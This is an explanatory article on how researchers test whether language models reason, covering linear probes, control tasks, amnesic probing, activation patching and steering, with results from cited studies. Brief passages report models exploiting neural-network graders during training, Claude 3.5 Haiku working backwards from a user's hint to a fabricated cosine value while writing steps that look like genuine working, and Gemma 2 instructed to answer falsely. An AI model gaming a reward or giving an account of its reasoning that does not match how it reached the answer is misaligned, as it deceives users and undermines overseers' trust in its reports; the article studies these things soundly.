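# How to test whether language models reason: probes, changed steps and reworded problems

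## What is in question when we ask whether a model reasons?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many of the newer ones write out a long solution before they answer, and their makers call them reasoning models. Whether they do reason depends partly on what "reason" means. It also depends on what happens inside the model between the question and the answer, and on whether the steps it writes have anything to do with that process. Researchers study these factual questions by reading the model's internal states, altering those states, changing the written steps, and rewording the problem or posing it in an unfamiliar setting.

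A competent model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there by at least three routes. It could recall "Austin" without using Texas, because Dallas, "capital" and Austin appeared together so often in its training text. It could compute "Texas" first and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it could write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", but then reach its answer the same way it would have without writing that sentence.

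The routes produce the same output but have different consequences. A memorised pair doesn't help a model answer for a small Texan town that the training text never mentioned alongside Austin, whereas a model that computes the state can answer for any town whose state it knows. And if the written sentence doesn't affect the answer, a person who reads it learns nothing about why the model gave that answer.

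### How a model computes its next word

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ, simplified a little, as

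$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is that activation after the attention part has added to it. Because each layer adds to its input, the activation at any depth is the original list plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. If an early layer adds something that stands for "Texas", a later layer can use it.

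The attention part moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores how well the current token matches each token up to that point, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the residual stream. In the Dallas sentence, information about "Dallas" can reach the last word, "is", where the model makes its prediction, only through attention. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that works on one token position at a time. Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming information and retrieving facts.

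A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The system picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

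Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model works out an intermediate result without writing it out, it must do so early enough for a later layer to use that result, so the number of layers limits the number of such steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, cites a theoretical result to this effect and experiments in which models with too few layers failed at chained questions.

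A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, loosens this limit. Once the model has written "Texas", the word is part of the input to every later forward pass, and each pass can use the model's full depth to build on it. Written steps can therefore help produce the answer, but the way models learn to write them doesn't settle whether they do so in a given case.

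### How a model learns to write out its reasoning

Training begins by giving the model the start of a passage and having it predict the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, states, "A base model does not answer you." Developers then train the base model on demonstrations of good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers.

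Developers usually add reinforcement learning to produce a reasoning model. The model tries problems, and the training procedure makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. DeepSeek described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and one for following the required format. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade the answer or the steps because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose and its responses grew longer.

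The written reasoning also changed in character. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" at which the model began to reconsider what it had already written, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the resulting model's output, found that phrases like "wait" or "alternatively" often mark these places. These phrases alone don't show that the model is catching its own mistakes, because the reward did not assess the steps themselves. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since the model is free to find whatever steps raise its accuracy. Such training makes helpful steps more common, but it may also reinforce phrases that merely accompany success, and "wait" was already in the pretraining text. Other developers train models on reasoning written by a stronger model, and those models learn the phrasing by imitation.

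### Three hypotheses

The tests bear on three accounts of what such a model does.

On one account, a model that reasons *builds intermediate results and goals*. An intermediate result is a value or fact that the solution needs, such as "Texas". A goal is an end point that the model sets before writing the text that leads to it, and that shapes that text. The activations must contain these results and goals, and later computation must depend on them.

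Another account is that the model *backtracks because it detects errors*, where backtracking means leaving or rechecking a line of reasoning it has already written. If so, the activations must differ between sound and faulty steps, and that difference must make "Wait" more likely. Alternatively, the model might write "Wait" after a certain length of text, or on problems that look hard, whether or not it has made a mistake. Either mechanism can produce a transcript in which the model backtracks and reaches the right answer.

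On the deflationary account, the model *runs a learned output policy*. This means it has learned in training to map context to suitable text, and it does so without computing the steps the text describes.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats reasoning as a sequential decision process. If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, then every language model is a policy, whatever goes on inside it. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) uses this description to argue for scepticism about whether models reason. He argues that a language model is a function from a context to a probability distribution over the next token, and that "reasoning" has become a name for a format of output. He prefers to call what models do "inference",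 in the statistical sense.

This description is correct, but it excludes very little. A program that carried out every step of a proof and then printed the next word would also be a function from contexts to probabilities, and so would a gigantic lookup table. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise a similar argument, that models cannot track truth because they only predict sequences. That argument wrongly infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. This reply shows only that prediction could have produced intermediate results, and we still have to find out whether it did. Højer's more substantial claim, which experiments can bear on, is that nothing in the training objective enforces logical consistency, so any consistency a model shows comes from regularities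 in its data.

"Pattern matching" is also a risky name for the deflationary account. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that neural networks in general solve problems by matching patterns, and that everyday human reasoning works the same way. If so, finding that a model matches patterns would not by itself distinguish it from people. Experiments can address the narrower dispute over what computes a given output and whether that computation contains the steps the solution needs.

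Whether a model reasons, in this sense, can differ from task to task, and even within one task. In the Dallas case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that a route through "Texas" and a direct shortcut operated side by side. A model might also actually compute its intermediate results and still produce "Wait" only as a learned pattern.

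### Why right answers and fluent steps settle so little

Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give the same answer to every test question yet work entirely differently inside, one using a method that generalises and the other a brittle shortcut. Leaked test questions make the problem worse. The survey cites a finding that a single copy of a benchmark in the pretraining data can inflate the score. Pan and colleagues describe a shortcut in arithmetic. Some models treated the operations in a problem as if their order did not matter, which is true of addition but not of subtraction. This gave right answers on problems built from a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the premises.

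Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model can work out an intermediate result and still get the question wrong. Pan and colleagues report work in which models failed two-step questions because they resolved the first step so late that too few layers remained to finish the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected many of the errors.

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, handled two kinds of calculation. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its internal computation did go through the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it still gave a confident figure. When it was given a hint that the final answer was 4, and still had to multiply the cosine by 5, it worked backwards from the hint and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The text of both solutions reads like ordinary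 working. These cases show that fluent steps can come from either kind of process, but they don't establish how often each occurs, since they were hand-picked and the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts the word "reasoning" for what models do, but finds it implausible that, for many of the problems models already solve, their written steps describe a corresponding underlying process.

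### Four grades of evidence

We can't tell from the output alone whether a model reasons, so it helps to sort experiments by how much they establish. The scheme here draws on criteria from the philosophy of representation and on the theory of causal inference, and uses "Texas" as the example throughout.

The weakest finding is that *the information is present*. Researchers collect activations from many prompts like the Dallas one, label each with the correct state, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the activations carry information about the state. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes this the first of three criteria for saying that part of a model represents something. This criterion is easy to meet because "Dallas" by itself determines "Texas", so a probe might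 be deriving the state from a trace of the city's name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes such results as associations, which do not justify causal claims.

The next kind of evidence shows that the model *uses* the information. The experimenter removes what the activation carries about the state, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the model still answers "Austin". Removing only that information is hard because the same list of numbers also carries the city, the grammar and much else, so a careless removal can spoil the answer for many other reasons. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the effect with that of removing randomly chosen parts of the same size, and checking whether unrelated abilities suffer as well.

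Evidence is stronger if it shows that the model uses the information *in the role the hypothesis gives it*. If an experimenter replaces "Texas" with "California" inside the model, the answer should become "Sacramento", whereas merely damaging the representation could produce any answer. Harding's third criterion similarly requires that a representation can be wrong, and that when it is, the rest of the system treats the input as though the false property were true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes whether misrepresentation belongs in the definition, but the swap is valuable either way because the hypothesis predicts one particular wrong answer. The same logic applies to written steps and backtracking. An experimenter can change "Texas" to "California" in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes to match, or induce the supposed error signal after a sound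 step and see whether the model rechecks that step.

Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful swap does not rule out other mechanisms that do the same job, or guarantee the same effect under conditions that weren't tested. The last grade is therefore that *the same holds when the problem changes*. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement for what counts as a model's belief. It should survive rephrasing, and one method of decoding should work across subject areas. They had seen probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true fall from over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

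Højer offers a way to put a number on stability. Take a change $t$ that preserves the logic of a problem $x$, and compare the model's next-token probabilities $\kappa$ before and after:

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

$V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tokens. The smaller the $\varepsilon$ that holds for all such changes, the less the model's predictions depend on irrelevant wording. Højer correctly adds that even a very small $\varepsilon$ would show only that the mapping is stable. Anyone can reword a question without examining the model's internals, and steady answers are then evidence about the ability but don't show how the model produces them. The swap shows that a model generally reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" only if it also works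 when the question is worded differently, and for El Paso as well as for Dallas.

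## What does it show when a probe can read an intermediate result?

A classifier may be able to tell from a model's activations that the sentence about Dallas involves Texas even if the model didn't work out "Texas" on the way to "Austin". The classifier may have learned for itself that Dallas is in Texas, or it may have picked up on the wording of the prompt. And even if the activations do contain "Texas", the model may never use it.

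### Building a probe

To probe for the state in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", researchers write the same sentence for several hundred cities, label each with its state, and save the activation at one layer and one token position, for example layer 10 at the word "is". They then train the probe on these activations:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. If there are $K$ states, $W$ is a grid of weights with $K$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $K$ numbers. Each row of $W$ turns the activation into a score for one state by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, and $b$ shifts that score up or down. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

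$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct states more probable, but doesn't change the language model. Finally, the researchers test the probe on cities they kept out of its training. If they trained it on Dallas and Houston but not El Paso, and it still outputs Texas for El Paso, it is detecting something that the activations for Texan cities have in common.

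This is called a linear probe because it only computes weighted sums of the activations before the softmax. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they can do little of the task themselves. A probe with a hidden layer, which makes it a small neural network, can extract information that the model stores in a more complicated form, but it can also do more of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

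### Mapping accuracy by layer and position

Researchers often train a separate probe for each layer and token position and arrange the accuracies in a grid. In the Dallas sentence, every token before "Dallas" should give chance accuracy, because a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. At "is", accuracy should start at chance in the input to the first layer and rise only after attention has moved information there from "Dallas". If "Texas" became readable there at layer 8 and "Austin" at layer 14, the order would fit a model that finds the state first. The reverse order would count against that account, at least for that position.

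A probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next without the model having learned anything new about its input. "Dallas" already settles the state, so the rise means that a simple probe can extract the state more easily. Comparing layers has another pitfall, which Hewitt and Liang found in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Linear probes for part of speech (noun, verb and so on) scored 97.2% on its first layer and 96.6% on its second. Word identity is also easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the higher score, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

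### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

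In an example with invented numbers, researchers studying the Dallas sentence could use cities from ten states and test the probes on new wordings about the same cities. For the control task, they would randomly assign each city to one of the ten states, so Dallas might be labeled as in Ohio in every wording.

| Probe (invented numbers) | Real states | Random states | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
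| With a hidden layer | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Linear | 91% | 38% | 53 points |

The probe with a hidden layer is more accurate but provides weaker evidence. It learns false city-state pairs almost as well as true ones, so it could score about 90% even if the activations only identified the city. The linear probe can't memorise that many arbitrary pairs, so it can reach 91% only if the activations already group the cities roughly by state.

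Hewitt and Liang's real results are similar. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4, higher than on the first, which reversed the layers' ranking by accuracy.

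Shuffling the labels separately for every example is a different check. Dallas may then get a different state each time it appears. The probe can't memorise anything that will help on the test set, so it should score at chance. A higher score would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as test examples that also appear in the training set. But a chance score doesn't rule out the kind of memorising that a control task measures.

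*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they don't resemble natural language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, each word gets only one random label, so the ideal solver simply memorises them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it look unselective, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which avoids tuning the probe's size by hand. Selectivity is best seen as a check for one particular shortcut, which differs between datasets.

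In a chain of thought, for instance, a probe can use a token's position as a shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained linear probes to predict the label. The model answered correctly more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could predict the label fairly well from position alone.

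The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful activation above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks. Control probes reached 0.615 when each position was given a fixed random label, and 0.552 when the real labels were shuffled among questions at the same position. Both scores are well below 0.836, so position explains little of the result.

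### When the probe reads the surface of the text

A probe that passes a memorisation check can still respond to something other than the property it is named after. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe for grammatical category that mainly identifies the word itself. Similarly, a probe for "the model has found an error" might respond to the word "wait".

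The usual control is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same training and test split. It might use word counts, sentence length or the position of a step. If it matches the probe, the probe gives no reason to think that the model has computed anything beyond those features. Even if the probe does better, the activations can't contain more information about the input than the whole text does, because the model computes them from the text. They can only make some of that information easier to extract, so the comparison is more informative when the text classifier is stronger.

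Shen and colleagues also propose the reverse analysis, which predicts the activations from known features. If the prediction gets worse when grammatical category is left out but word identity is kept, then category explains something about the activations that word identity doesn't. This handles correlated features better than an ordinary probe does, but it is still an observation, not an intervention.

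The choice of test examples matters too. Activations from a single chain of thought resemble one another, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each chain's activations together in either the training set or the test set. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) went further in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, where they probed for features that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. For their constructed stories, they trained on seven types of scenario and tested on an eighth, so a probe couldn't succeed by matching a plot from its training data.

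Testing probes on tasks they were not trained on often lowers their scores. When Mehrafarin and Konstas did this with their Llama probes, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The probes had picked up information that was partly general and partly specific to the task.

### An early attempt to recover a chain of reasoning

Reasoning involves intermediate results and the relations between them. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to recover these relations as a tree, with the statements needed for an answer at the bottom and the steps that build on them higher up. Their method, MechanisticProbe, worked from attention patterns instead of activations. It used the last token's attention to each statement at each layer to predict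 which statements were useful and how high in the tree each useful one belonged.

They kept the classifier simple. It labelled each case by comparing it with the most similar training cases. They also compared its score, $S$, with the score on a network with random weights:

$$\text{probing score} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{1 - S_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 0 means no improvement over the random network, and 1 means perfect recovery. The values below are percentages.

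One task was to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not do this without further training, and its scores for picking out the useful numbers ranged from 6 to 26. After training on the task, it answered at least 91% of test questions correctly and the scores rose to between 77 and 94. The useful numbers became readable in the lower layers, and the final choice among them became clear only at layer 10 of 12, which fits a two-stage procedure.

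The results on problems in ordinary language were less tidy, because the score for finding the tree's useful statements did not always match the model's accuracy. On simple logic puzzles, the score fell from 45 to 9 as the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, yet LLaMA, the Meta model being tested, still answered 86% of the longest puzzles correctly. On school science questions, the score was about 97, but the model answered only 56% correctly. Comparing the model with a random network also can't rule out that a trained model attends to useful statements because they share words with the question.

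The paper concluded that the models often do reason step by step internally. This is plausible for GPT-2 on the number task, but for LLaMA the probe supports only the weaker claim that attention carries some information about the tree. All the tasks needed a single-token answer, and most of the trees were shallow, so the study provides little evidence about models that write long solutions.

### Predicting which written steps matter

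Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied long solutions in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They asked whether a model's activations can be used to identify which sentences in its chain of thought it needs to reach its answer. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only problems that a model solved with its written reasoning but failed in at least four of five attempts without it.

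To label the sentences, the researchers cut each solution down to the shortest opening part that still led to the right answer. They then removed sentences from it as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was not too unlikely for the model to write. They labeled the sentences that remained, between 17% and 30% on average, as important, and those discarded in a first pass as removable. Nearly half got no label, so the probe was not tested on borderline cases.

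The probe took the activations from every layer, averaged over the words of a sentence. With equal numbers of important and removable sentences, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations, with the preceding text | 80–84% |
| Activations for the sentence on its own | about 57–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the text | at most 60% |
| Activations, with random labels | 50% |

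Predictors based on word counts, sentence embeddings or a combination of surface features such as position and length also did worse than the main probe, as did a language model fine-tuned on the text. The probe was predicting a sentence's importance before the model had written the sentences that would depend on it, because activations reflect only the text so far.

The main probe had a hidden layer, which raises the worry about powerful probes, but a linear probe with access to the same layers still reached 75–80% accuracy on HARP and about 80–86% on MATH-500. The result could also be circular, because the team had used the model's internals to decide which sentences to try removing. When they instead tried removing sentences in random order and trained new probes on the resulting labels, accuracy was still 75–83%.

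Other parts of the design may also inflate the result. The team divided sentences, not whole problems, between training and test sets, so sentences from one solution could end up in both. Important sentences are more common in some solutions than in others, so a probe could score better by recognising the problem. The team also reported the best test accuracy from any point in training. The comparison with Gemini is uneven too, because the probe had labelled examples and Gemini had only instructions. The fine-tuned text model is a fairer comparison, and it scored closer to the probe but still below it.

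In one of the paper's results, a probe on one model's activations predicted which sentences mattered to a second model about as well as a probe on the second model's own activations. So the information need not be private to the model that wrote the solution. Any of these models seems to extract it by reading the text. This suggests a more modest interpretation of the title's claim that the models "know" what is important.

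### Presence without use

A model can carry information that it doesn't use to produce its answer. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word representations through a network with random weights, a linear probe could still read parts of speech from the output with 96.3% accuracy, nearly matching its accuracy on ELMo's second layer. The network hadn't been trained to use parts of speech, and only preserved information that was already in the word representations.

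Hou and colleagues recognised this problem and disabled some of GPT-2's attention heads. Disabling the 10% most sensitive to the size of the numbers sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disabling 40% of those sensitive to position in the list made little difference. This shows that the size-sensitive heads matter, but any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need to compare sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model follows the tree the probe recovered.

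More controls on the probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Two models could have identical activations up to layer 10, where a probe finds "Texas", but differ in their later layers, with one using "Texas" to retrieve "Austin" and the other going straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The probe gives the same result for both because it doesn't measure anything after layer 10. To tell the models apart, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing what the probe found, a method called amnesic probing.

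## How do researchers test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

Suppose a probe can read "Texas" at layer 10 in the sentence about Dallas. To find out whether the model needs "Texas" to reach "Austin", researchers change the activation at layer 10, let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the answer changes. They can remove something from the activation, replace part of it with part of an activation from another run, or add something to it.

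### Removing information

The simplest removal method is zero ablation, which replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zeros. If the model then fails, later layers depended on something in that output, but not necessarily on information about Texas. A head can add nearly the same numbers on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant and removes what is specific to this prompt. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some unrelated text. In each case, the control is to ablate other randomly chosen components of the same kind.

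These methods remove everything a component contributes, which is usually much more than one intermediate result. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed only what a linear probe can read. If the probe reads a property along a direction $w$ of length 1, the altered activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe trained on the altered activations may find another direction that still predicts the property, so researchers repeat the procedure until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

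They tried this on BERT, an early Google language model, removing each property just before the model predicts the word at each position. With nothing removed, BERT got about 94% of the words right. In a separate test for each property, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
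|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The result for part of speech is convincing because removing random dimensions did little harm. Removing grammatical relations did even more harm, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them. It took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and losing any 738 ruins the model. A probe could identify phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing them did no damage.

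Removing a direction can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained only its final prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed the model. Six properties are few for measuring a correlation, but the phrase-start result doesn't depend on it. That result applies only to the last layer, though, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so a model may keep using a property after it has supposedly been erased.

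### Replacing and adding information

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. For the Dallas sentence, the researcher might also run the model on "the capital of the state containing Oakland is", save an activation, and insert it into the Dallas run. The unchanged Dallas run is called the clean run, and the Oakland run is called the counterfactual run.

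To measure the effect, researchers usually compare logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before the softmax. Let $m$ be the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". The normalised patching effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{counterfactual}} - m_{\text{clean}}}$$

The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it moves the model all the way to its preference in the Oakland run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m$ is −4 in the clean run and +6 in the Oakland run. A patch that brings $m$ to +3.5 has an effect of (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, and the model now prefers "Sacramento". A patch that brings $m$ to −1 has an effect of 0.3, but the model still answers "Austin". The average effect doesn't show how many answers change, so both are worth reporting.

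A change to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce that one wrong answer out of tens of thousands of tokens. This advantage mostly disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as "true" and "false", because any large enough disturbance can change one to the other.

When a patch changes a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the copied activation may carry the city or the answer rather than the state. A stricter test copies only the supposed state direction, taken from a run on "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". The model should output "Los Angeles" if the patch copies the answer, but "Sacramento", which is the answer to neither prompt, if it copies the state. As a control, researchers can patch from a sentence about Houston, because the state is still Texas and the answer should stay "Austin".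 They can also patch a random direction, or a token position that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of copying a value from another run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be the average activation on prompts about Californian cities minus the average on prompts about Texan ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer moves towards "Sacramento", later layers can respond to that direction. But the model may not rely on it in normal runs, so steering works best alongside a removal test. Researchers use a random direction of the same length as a control and also check that the model still writes sensible text. Large values of $\alpha$ are risky, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some published experiments multiply feature values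 by as much as 15.

The same techniques work on longer outputs. Researchers have patched the internal states behind written reasoning steps and behind rhyme words that a model seems to choose in advance.

### A network that carries the intermediate results but doesn't pass them on

In most language tasks nobody knows exactly which intermediate results to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a formula. They trained small networks of the same general type as GPT to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, counted from the right and starting at 0. The answer is

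$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15 and the digit at position 2 is 0. An obvious way to find the digit of $N$ at position $D$ in base $B$ is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by $B$.

Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases absent from their training data. Linear probes found the expected intermediate results at the token for $D$, just before the marker where the network begins its answer. The probes' $R^2$, the share of the variation in a result that they predict, was 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for $N/B^D$. A linear formula using only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.25 and 0.50, so the probes weren't just relying on simple correlations with the inputs.

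These quantities were already substantially decodable from untrained networks with random weights, so decoding them from the trained networks may not show that those networks work out the quotient at the $D$ token and pass it to the positions that write the answer. The decisive test was patching. The answer positions can get information from the $D$ token only through attention, so Darade and Thorat replaced what these positions read there with what they would have read in a run on a prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs.

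For example, the answer for 255 in base 16 at position 1 is 15. If the other prompt has 100 in place of 255, its quotient rounds down to 6 and its answer is 6, so answer positions that read the quotient should switch to 6. In the experiment, the answer never changed when the other prompt had a different number or a different base. When the position differed, the networks gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were using the $D$ token to determine which digit to find, and the information about $N$ and $B$ that the probes could read there had no effect by this route.

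Darade and Thorat then searched for a smaller set of attention connections that could do the task. Keeping about a fifth of them preserved 93.4% accuracy, and in this reduced network the number, the base and the position mostly travelled separately to the answer positions. They did not determine what happens once this information arrives, so the networks might still perform a division there. Their results do rule out the particular route that the probes suggested. Patching one ingredient at a time is a good way to test such a route, but it needs a task in which the ingredients can vary independently.

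### Decoding and causal effect come apart in both directions

The base-digit networks carry information that a later computation doesn't use. In other cases, an activation affects the output even though a probe can extract little from it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the layers where a token affected a model's prediction were not the layers where probes worked best on it. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model divides a picture into squares, treats each as a token, and makes its prediction from a separate summary token. They took a picture with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. For the shape that appeared in both, they copied the token's activation from the two-shape picture into the model's run on the one-shape picture. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although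 the square looked the same in both pictures. Linear probes recovered the total count poorly from such tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the same tokens no longer changed the prediction.

The summary token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only near the end, possibly because later layers were still writing to the token and overwrote the patch. The pattern held over 20 pairs of pictures. With more shapes, patches often moved the count part of the way, such as from 1 to 2 when the source picture had 3. This suggests that the middle layers hold rough or partial information. The model may also store the count in those layers in a form that a linear probe can't read. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that an activation doesn't matter.

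Even for a single probe, the directions it reads can differ from those that affect the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that was told to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

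Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups was smaller (12.2% and 8.5%). Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more truthful. The features therefore seem to push the answer in one direction without controlling whether the model lies.

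Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the direction did have an effect. But the experiment undermines the assumption that the model relies on the features a probe weights most. The weights ignore how strongly each feature is active. When the team accounted for this, 16 features were enough to change 17.6% of answers. The team tested only one layer of one model, with two possible answers, so it's hard to say how large the gap would be elsewhere.

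### When other components compensate

An ablation can have little effect because other parts of the model make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then reported it for single attention heads across ordinary text.

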